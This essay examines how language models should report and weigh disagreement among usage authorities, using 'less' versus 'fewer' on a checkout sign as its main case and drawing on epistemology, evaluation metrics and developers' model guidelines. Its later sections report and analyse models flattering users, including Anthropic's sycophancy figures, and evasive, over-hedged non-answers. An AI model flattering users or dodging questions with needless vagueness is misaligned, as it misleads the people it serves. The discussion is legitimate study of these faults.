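### Reporting by register and country

Suppose an editor codes 12 current authorities on one form. Nine accept it, two restrict it and one rejects it, which is 75, 17 and 8 percent. (These numbers, and the details below, are invented.)

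If both restricting authorities allow the form only in informal writing, the editor can drop the middle label and report more clearly that 11 of the 12 authorities accept the form in informal writing and nine in formal writing.

Country could matter just as much. If six of the authorities are British and all six accept the form without restriction, then only three of the six American authorities do. Three-quarters of the whole list would accept it, but that figure would be wrong for a writer in either country.

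A model can make this mistake and still get the total right. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups still reports the correct overall figure of 50 percent. Checking each group separately reveals the error, but results for small groups are unstable. With six authorities per country, a single new edition moves the result by 17 percentage points.

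### Authorities that copy one another

Twelve authorities may represent far fewer than 12 independent judgments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He argues that the novice shouldn't side with a group just because it is larger. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement gives the novice no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

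Goldman states the condition in terms of probability. Suppose expert Y already believes a claim H. Agreement from a second expert, X, adds evidence only if

P(X believes H | Y believes H, and H is true) > P(X believes H | Y believes H, and H is false)

The vertical bar means "given that." A blind follower agrees with Y whether or not H is true, so both probabilities are 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. X's agreement adds evidence as long as X would sometimes have noticed if Y had been wrong, even if X is not fully independent of Y.

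Usage authorities often fail this test, at least partly. Two Oxford books describe the split infinitive in the same words. Smith cites earlier scholars who call traditional usage rules "received ideas" with no known source and argue that writers value the rules as a tradition, whatever their benefits. A rule could therefore appear in a dozen guides without anyone having checked it.

Other philosophers think Goldman went too far. David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), denies that copied opinions are generally worthless. If someone is good at picking reliable experts, their choice of whom to follow gives a novice some evidence. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that relying on another expert is compatible with thinking for oneself. An editor who adopts Chicago's rule after looking for sentences where it fails has relied on Chicago but also checked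 its work. These objections show that borrowed opinions can count as evidence, but not that 12 of them count as much as 12 separate ones.

Goldman's argument also fits conventions less well than it fits medicine or physics. He treated experts as evidence of a truth that does not depend on them, but conventions spread partly through copying. If 11 publishers adopt Chicago's comma rule without thinking about it, their authors still have to follow it. A plain count is the right measure for someone who wants to know which rule they are likely to meet. Adjusting for copying matters when the count is used as evidence of good judgment, or of what authorities outside the list would decide.

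### The effective number of sources

A standard formula from statistics makes that allowance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their verdicts, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The formula comes from how much an average varies by chance. The average of n independent verdicts has 1/n of the variance of a single verdict. If the verdicts are correlated, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent verdicts whose average would have the same variance.

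For the 12 invented authorities, with r at 0.3, the calculation is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8. Adding more books of the same kind barely raises the result. Twenty-four would count as about 3.0, and the result would stay below 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many were added.

This changes how far the editor can generalize. With 12 independent authorities drawn at random, the 75 percent would have a standard error of about 13 points. With 2.8, it is about 26 points, so even the claim that most authorities accept the form is uncertain. If the user cares only about these 12 authorities, nine out of 12 is an exact result.

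Estimating r is hard. An editor could measure how often the authorities agree across many disputes, but that would exaggerate the copying. Guides may all reject "ain't" because their authors separately reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Shared wording, publishers and authors are better signs of copying, but they don't yield a precise number, so it is safer to try several values. With r at 0.1 the 12 authorities count as 5.7, and with r at 0.5 they count as 1.8. The formula also uses one average r for every pair. If three of the books come from Oxford and the rest are unrelated, it is more accurate to merge those three.

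### Comparing a model's figures with the count

Suppose a model says that 95 percent of authorities accept the form, 5 percent restrict it and none reject it. Total variation distance measures how far this is from the true 75, 17 and 8 percent:

TV = ½ × the sum of |reported share − true share| over all the labels

The differences are 20, 12 and 8 points. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20. We halve the total because every point the model wrongly adds to one label is missing from another. The result is the share of authorities that would have to move to a different label to correct the model's answer.

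A test should also record which label gained, because the distance does not show the direction of the error. The first model overstates acceptance, which gives false certainty. A model that reported 55, 37 and 8 percent would also be off by 20 points, but it would understate acceptance and give false balance.

A small distance can also hide a missing opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70, 20 and 10 percent across three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 10 points, but the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten gave. The model that reported 95, 5 and 0 percent likewise left out the one authority that rejects the form.

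### Coverage and validity

Most answers about usage contain no percentages, so a test also has to check which opinions they mention. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

coverage = opinions that people hold and the answer includes / all the opinions that people hold

validity = opinions that people hold and the answer includes / all the opinions in the answer

Suppose some authorities accept a form, some restrict it to informal writing and some reject it. A model mentions the first two positions and adds that British law requires the form, which nobody believes. Its answer includes two of the three real positions, so its coverage is 2/3. Two of the three positions it lists are real, so its validity is also 2/3. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, but any that nobody holds would lower its validity.

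No published benchmark applies these measures to usage. The largest test of coverage with human raters used political and personal questions, such as whether the government should make gun laws stricter. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans for 60 such questions in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's view as covered by an answer if its members rated that answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

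The models covered an average of 35 to 41 percent of the views, and all eight together covered only 69 percent. They date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better. The test did not measure validity.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a score that weights each view by how many people hold it. On the gun question, an answer that included two of the six views covered only 33 percent of them, but about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views. The weighted score suits usage better, because leaving out one eccentric guide matters less than leaving out half the manuals. The models averaged 48 percent on the weighted score. An imaginary model that represented only the largest group on each question would have scored 52 percent, higher than seven of the eight real models. The researchers suggest this is partly because members of a large group rate the same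 answer differently, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

Training can raise coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a small model for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating itself. Its average score rose from 16.6 to 46.7 out of 100, while prompting the untrained model for several perspectives achieved 27.2. But the reward didn't penalize the model for giving views that weren't on the list, so it gave the model little reason to improve its validity. Another model wrote the reference views, and people then reviewed them. For English usage, verdicts copied from real manuals would make better reference views.

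Models have trouble with validity in other tests. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which uses arguments from online debates, models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. A model could make the same mistake with usage advice by presenting "avoid it in formal writing" and "use it only informally" as rival opinions. *PERSPECTRA* reports that its debate data include loosely related comments and that people checked only part of the data, so some of the errors may come from the data.

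Improving one measure can worsen the other. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) applies similar measures to creative tasks, including listing unusual uses for common objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Between 94 and 98 percent of the output from five open-weight models resembled something a person had written, but it covered only 35 to 47 percent of what people wrote. A second sample of people covered about 89 percent. Making the models' word choices more random raised coverage on the object task from 21 to 50 percent but lowered the share of output within the human range from 97 to 92 percent. Some loss of validity may be harmless in a list of uses for a rope, but an invented rule in an answer about grammar could end up in someone's report.

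The wording of a question can also affect how much disagreement a model reports. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in Reddit discussions and found that the answers covered fewer of those opinions when users revealed what they believed. Someone who writes "I know split infinitives are wrong, but can I use one here?" might therefore hear less about the authorities who accept split infinitives, so a test of usage answers should include such questions. The paper also found that models were poor at ranking opinions by popularity, which is a reason to count the authorities' verdicts instead of asking a model which opinion is most common.

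### Words for proportions

A model with an accurate count still has to put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions, such as estimates of the chance of a flood. The models had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain," and the certainty of the prediction with one of seven others. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and deducted points for phrases it never used.

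GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices closely matched experts' definitions of the phrases. The next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others did much worse. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood compared with the experts' definitions, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly.

None of the models scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain," whether the prediction rested on the equivalent of 50 observations or 950. Stating the exact figures in the prompt did not help. The scores depend partly on the scoring method, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 when the researchers judged certainty by how widely the estimates varied. If models have a similar weakness when answering questions about usage, they would make a verdict based on two guides sound as well supported as one based on forty.

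The experiment did not include words for shares of a group, such as "most." "Most authorities accept it" is true at both 75 and 95 percent, so a model that was wrong by 20 points could write the same sentence as one that had counted correctly. "Nine of the 12 manuals I checked" avoids this problem, if the model did check them.

### Simulated experts

Counting verdicts is slow, but evidence from another subject suggests that having a model play 12 editors and vote would be an unreliable substitute. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 online discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion.

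Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 percent ended in full agreement. Simulated versions of the same groups agreed 85 percent of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode. Their agreement did not show that they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 99 percent of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

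Many usage disputes, unlike logic puzzles, have no correct answer. Shao also simulated five classroom groups, with 20 students in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the simulated groups agreed less than the real ones. That sample is too small to establish a pattern, but the result means a developer can't simply subtract a fixed amount from simulated agreement. Nobody knows whether 12 simulated editors would agree too much or too little about singular "they".

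The simulated editors would not be independent even if they voted separately. On the original puzzle, the reasoning-mode participants all gave the same answer in 91 percent of groups even when they could not see one another's messages. They were right each time, so the agreement may reflect skill at a well-known puzzle. But simulated editors would also share one model's training, including any outdated advice in it. If their verdicts were correlated at 0.9, a hundred of them would count as about 1.1 independent sources.

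Asking the model directly how authorities divide may be better. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicole Meister and others, who found that models were generally more accurate when they reported a population's opinions than when they produced sample responses for it. The model's figures would still be estimates, and a developer could check their accuracy only by comparing them with a count of real manuals.

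## What a model should say when asked for a ruling

A model can know exactly how authorities disagree and still give a poor answer. Suppose a supermarket sign writer tells the model that an editor called "10 items or less" wrong because shoppers can count items, so the sign should say "fewer." The sign writer asks who is right. The model could rule for one of them, only describe the disagreement, or describe it and suggest wording for the sign.

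### "Less" and "fewer"

English speakers have used "less" with things they can count for more than a thousand years. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example, from about 888, is a phrase in King Alfred's translation of Boethius that means "with less words." The Old English noun had an ending that meant "of," so the phrase was literally "with less of words." When English lost that ending, "less of words" became "less words."

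The earliest known objection to using "less" for a number came from Robert Baker, in *Reflections on the English Language* (1770). Baker acknowledged that people most commonly used "less" this way, but wrote, "I should think Fewer would do better." He found "no fewer than a hundred" more elegant and more strictly proper than "no less than a hundred." Gilman's 1989 usage guide describes how later writers turned this preference into an absolute rule.

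Most authorities still teach the rule. Chicago and AP both tell writers to use "fewer" for things they can count. Garner thinks the few supermarkets that write "15 or fewer items" are the more literate ones. The guide authors in Smith's study upheld the rule almost as strictly as the ban on "between you and I."

But Smith scored the general rule, and "10 items or less" is a narrower question. Miles and dollars can be counted, but almost everyone writes "less than 50 miles" and "$20 or less" because the number gives an amount. The American Heritage Dictionary notes that "less" also occurs with plural nouns in "or less," as in "25 words or less," and in "no less than," the phrase Baker disliked. Robert Allen's *Pocket Fowler's Modern English Usage* defends supermarket signs with "less" because they refer to a total amount, and calls "fewer" on such signs misguidedly pedantic.

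Most authorities therefore support the editor on the general rule, but on this phrase the user has the support of a very old usage and a respectable minority of authorities.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that the model should not adopt a viewpoint merely by guessing what the user would like.

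In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares this version with an earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The version from October 2025 is therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, though some of the wording has changed. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

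OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts questions into three kinds. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence and reliable sources. On a question of taste, such as whether anchovy ice cream is good, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should plainly condemn genocide and slavery.

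"Who is right about the sign?" does not fit neatly into any of these. What Chicago advises and how long people have used "less" this way are factual questions. Whether "fewer" sounds better is a matter of taste. Whether "10 items or less" should count as a mistake is normative, like the question about euthanasia, but hardly moral. What to put on the sign is a practical question. The closest example in the 2025 document is about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer gives the advantages of each option and explains which owners it might suit.

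A model that treated the whole question as a moral one would describe the disagreement and decline to take a side. OpenAI's reason for such restraint is that forming opinions is a core part of people's autonomy and identity. That is a good reason to be careful about the nonbinary "they," or about telling people that their dialect is inferior, but a weak reason to withhold advice about the wording of a checkout sign.

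OpenAI also asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support." In science, the best-supported view is usually also the most widely accepted. Here the two criteria conflict, because most guides favor "fewer" while the evidence of use favors "less." A model can report both facts separately. If it combined them into one weight for each side, the user could not tell whether "well supported" meant that editors approve of a form or that people write it.

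### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behavior the company wants its model to have. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Several passages in the document apply to usage questions.

Claude should be calibrated, meaning it should express no more or less confidence in a belief than it has. It should also avoid deliberately vague answers, though it may openly decline to answer.

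Claude may also answer within a framework if the context makes the framework clear. For example, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without implying that it accepts the teaching. It can likewise answer within a named standard, as in "AP style uses 'fewer' here." But the supermarket's editor has not mentioned a manual, so if Claude applied AP's rule without naming it, the editor would mistake one publisher's rule for a rule of English.

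Finally, Anthropic warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This could conflict with the demand for clear answers, since giving millions of people the same clear answer may make their writing more alike.

### Three replies

The first reply gives a ruling:

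> Your editor is right. "Less" is for things you can't count and "fewer" is for things you can, so the sign should say "10 items or fewer."

This answer leaves out the authorities who defend the sign, so it fails OpenAI's requirement to describe significant views fairly. It is also more confident than the evidence allows, so it fails Anthropic's calibration test. And it states the rule so broadly that "less than 50 miles" would be a mistake. If the user had said that the supermarket follows AP style, "AP style calls for 'fewer'" would have been a good answer.

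The second reply avoids a ruling:

> Some people prefer "fewer" with things you can count, while others are comfortable with "less." The best choice depends on your audience and the style you prefer.

Every sentence in the reply is true, but the user learns almost nothing from it. It omits that most guides teach the editor's rule, so it fails OpenAI's test of proportion. It also breaks Anthropic's rule against deliberate vagueness if the model knows how the authorities divide and uses "some" and "others" to avoid saying so. If the model doesn't know, it should admit that and offer to look it up.

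The third reply reports the division and makes a recommendation:

> Your editor is following a rule found in most usage guides and style manuals, which is to use "fewer" for things you can count. But "10 items or less" is very common on checkout signs, and some guides defend it. I'd write "Up to 10 items," which avoids the argument.

This meets both developers' requirements. It also corrects the assumption behind "Who is right?" that one of the two must be wrong. OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises in an August 2026 revision, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The British supermarket chain Tesco adopted the suggested wording in 2008, on the advice of the Plain English Campaign.

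The user did not ask for a new sign, so the last sentence goes beyond the question. It fits OpenAI's aim of serving what people want rather than following their words literally. But the October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns models not to treat a prediction of what someone might decide as a decision they have made. The model may therefore suggest "Up to 10 items," but if it is editing a file of signs, it should ask before making the change.

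### The argument for recommending

The case for adding a recommendation can be set out in steps:

1. Most people who ask for a ruling have something to write and must choose one form.
2. A report of how authorities divide often does not tell them which form to choose.
3. The model often knows something that does help, such as who will read the text or whether another wording avoids the problem.
4. An adviser who can help someone with such a choice should do so, if the help costs little, misleads nobody and leaves the person free to decide.
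5. A short recommendation, given with its reason, meets those conditions.
6. So a model should usually recommend a form as well as report the disagreement.

The first premise is true of the sign writer but not of a student researching the history of "fewer." The student needs the report, and a recommendation would distract from it. The second premise is false when a manual settles the matter, because "AP style calls for 'fewer'" already tells a journalist what to write.

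The third premise fails when the model has no information about the setting and no neutral wording to offer. Even then, it may be able to give useful advice. For a serial comma in a simple list, it can suggest choosing either practice and using it consistently.

The fourth premise is a moral claim about advisers, and someone could reject it. A reference librarian might think it best to hand over the books and let readers decide. That is reasonable when the reader has time to study them. But the sign writer has asked for help with four words, and would probably have to read several usage guides to reach the suggestion the model can make in one sentence.

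The fifth premise is easier to attack, because the cost of one recommendation may be small while the cost of millions is not.

### Whether models would standardize the language

A columnist who recommends "fewer" influences some readers, but another columnist may recommend "less." If one model gives everybody the same advice, readers get no opposing advice to balance it. The model may then be trained on text that its own advice has shaped.

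A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let x be the share of writers who use the more common form, and m the share who follow a model that always recommends it. If everyone else copies the writing around them, the share in the next round is

x′ = x + m(1 − x)

As a made-up example, suppose that 60 percent of writers use "fewer" on signs and 25 percent follow the model each round. After one round, 70 percent use "fewer," and after five rounds just over 90 percent do. The model has turned a modest majority into a near convention, although nobody has found a new reason to prefer "fewer."

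Real writers don't behave so simply, but the calculation shows why a model should not recommend a form to everyone just because the majority uses it. Advice that depends on the setting has a weaker effect. A journalist who follows AP style would still get "fewer," a novelist whose character is reading a sign could keep "less," and a writer who has used one form throughout a report would keep it.

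A model that refuses to recommend a form still influences usage, because its own prose has to use one form or the other. The evidence on how models edit also suggests that they often change wording without being asked. Users can resist an open recommendation more easily than a silent edit because they can see the recommendation and reject it.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. As with "ain't," millions of warnings that some readers object could keep those readers objecting. A model should therefore cite readers' objections only when there is some reason to expect them. There is one here, because the sign writer's editor has already objected, but there wouldn't be for a text message to a friend.

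### Whether users will accept an unwelcome answer

The sign writer probably hopes to hear that the editor is wrong. A developer that wants satisfied customers has a reason to let the model agree, and the model can flatter the writer more easily when it recommends an answer than when it only reports what the guides recommend.

This pressure does sometimes affect models' answers. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, that it found sycophantic behavior in 25 percent of conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. These two subjects were exceptions among those it studied, and the figures do not cover grammar. But a complaint about an editor is partly about a relationship, so a model may be more likely to take sides than if the user had asked only about "less."

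Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An easy test is to have the editor ask instead, "Our sign writer insists on 'less.' Who's right?" The model should give the same account of the guides and the same suggestion for the sign. If it tells both the editor and the sign writer that they are right, it is flattering at least one of them.

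A model can avoid flattering the user without siding with the editor. The user is correct that the phrase is common and has defenders, and a model that left this out to seem independent would also mislead. An honest answer serves the user better than flattery, because a sign writer who goes back to the editor with "the AI told me you're wrong" may then have to explain why Chicago supports the editor.

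The developers' rules do not guarantee that models behave this way. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec, so someone would have to run the two-question test to find out.

### Whether qualifications waste the reader's time

Many users want to know what to write without hearing how authorities disagree. OpenAI has acted on similar complaints. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary "caveats, and overly declarative phrasing," according to its release notes. These faults are opposites, so a developer cannot fix one simply by training the model toward the other.

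OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. The same test works for reporting disagreement. The sign writer needs to know that most guides teach the editor's rule, because that affects how to reply to the editor. Mentioning Robert Baker and King Alfred would not change what the writer does, so the third reply leaves them out, though someone who asked where the rule came from would need both.

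Length is a poor measure of how hedged a reply is. The third reply has 54 words and the evasive one has 35, but the evasive one is almost all qualifications. "Most guides teach your editor's rule" is a fact about the dispute, and the model can state it firmly without weakening the answer.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking gives a model reason to drop needless hedges but keep the ones that prevent a false ruling. A model can say "I'd change it" about "ain't" in a cover letter with almost no qualification, but removing every qualification from a ruling on "10 items or less" would produce the first reply, which is false.

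### Whether a model may side with a minority

The user might reply, "Fine, but is 'less' actually wrong?" A model that finds Allen's argument persuasive would have to disagree with most of the guides. Philosophers have debated a similar problem, which they call peer disagreement. Roughly, two people are peers on a question if they have the same relevant evidence and are equally good at judging it.

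In a well-known example from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely until they check. Neither may dismiss the other without a reason independent of the disputed reasoning, such as having noticed that the other was drunk.

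Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On finding that an adviser disagrees, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, on learning only that a disagreement of this kind would arise. Suppose that you and one peer each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. When you disagree, either you are right and the peer is wrong, or the reverse. Each has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, so your chance of being right is 50 percent. If a second independent peer also disagrees with you, it becomes

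(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.032 / 0.16 = 20 percent

If the second peer copied the first, the chance would stay at 50 percent. A model that disagrees with a dozen guides should therefore check how many of their verdicts are independent before deferring to them.

Thomas Kelly thinks the equal weight view gives too little importance to the original evidence. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argues that if one of two peers has reasoned well and the other badly, the one who reasoned well need not give up the better-supported conclusion. In a 2010 paper he gives more weight to other people's opinions, arguing that what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the disagreement, and that the agreement of many independent peers may outweigh everything else. But someone who has reasoned badly usually feels just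 as sure as someone who has reasoned well, so a model cannot use "I reasoned well" as a test unless it can check its reasoning in some other way.

The model does have a reason to discount some of the guides that would satisfy Christensen. Many repeat traditional rules without checking how people write, while Gilman examined a large number of real examples. A model can notice this difference before it decides whether "less" is acceptable. But the difference mainly makes Gilman more reliable about usage. It does not show that careful writers' use of a form makes it correct, and a guide author can accept all of Gilman's examples and still prefer "fewer."

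Elga notes that two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so neither may have counted the other as a peer to begin with. He concludes that the equal weight view does not force them to give up their opinions. A linguist and a strict guide author might be in the same position, since they disagree about what makes any form correct. Christensen's requirement is harder to meet in their case, because the linguist's only reason for distrusting the guide author may be the principle they disagree about.

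A model may take a minority position if it has a reason that does not assume the majority is wrong, and if it tells the user that the position is a minority one. It may never take a minority position about what the guides contain, since anyone can check that. When it recommends a form, it should usually give the user's situation more weight than its own opinion of the rule. If the user is taking an editing test that follows Chicago style, the model should recommend "fewer" even if it thinks Baker started a pointless tradition.

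Users should not count the model as another independent authority, because it learned from text that includes usage guides and the arguments against them.

### Marking an opinion as an opinion

Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, a model asked for its opinion should present the answer as subjective rather than uncertain. "I think 'less' is fine" is ambiguous because it could express a preference for "less" or an unchecked belief that the guides accept it. OpenAI lists "I think" among the phrases for a guess that might be wrong. A model can state a preference more clearly with "I'd keep 'less'" and a gap in knowledge with "I haven't checked the current AP stylebook."

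The 2025 document also says that a model pressed to pick a side should remind users that its answer does not necessarily reflect its developer's view. That reminder could be useful in an argument over the nonbinary "they," but it would waste the reader's time in an answer about a checkout sign.

A reason helps more than a disclaimer, because the user can judge it without trusting the model. If the sign writer insists on knowing whether "less" is wrong, the model could answer:

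> I wouldn't call it wrong. The sign limits the total, much as "$10 or less" does. That's my own judgment, though, and most guides teach the rule your editor is using.

The model should not replace "my own judgment" with "many people feel" or "linguists agree." Either phrase would make the model's opinion sound like a finding about other people.
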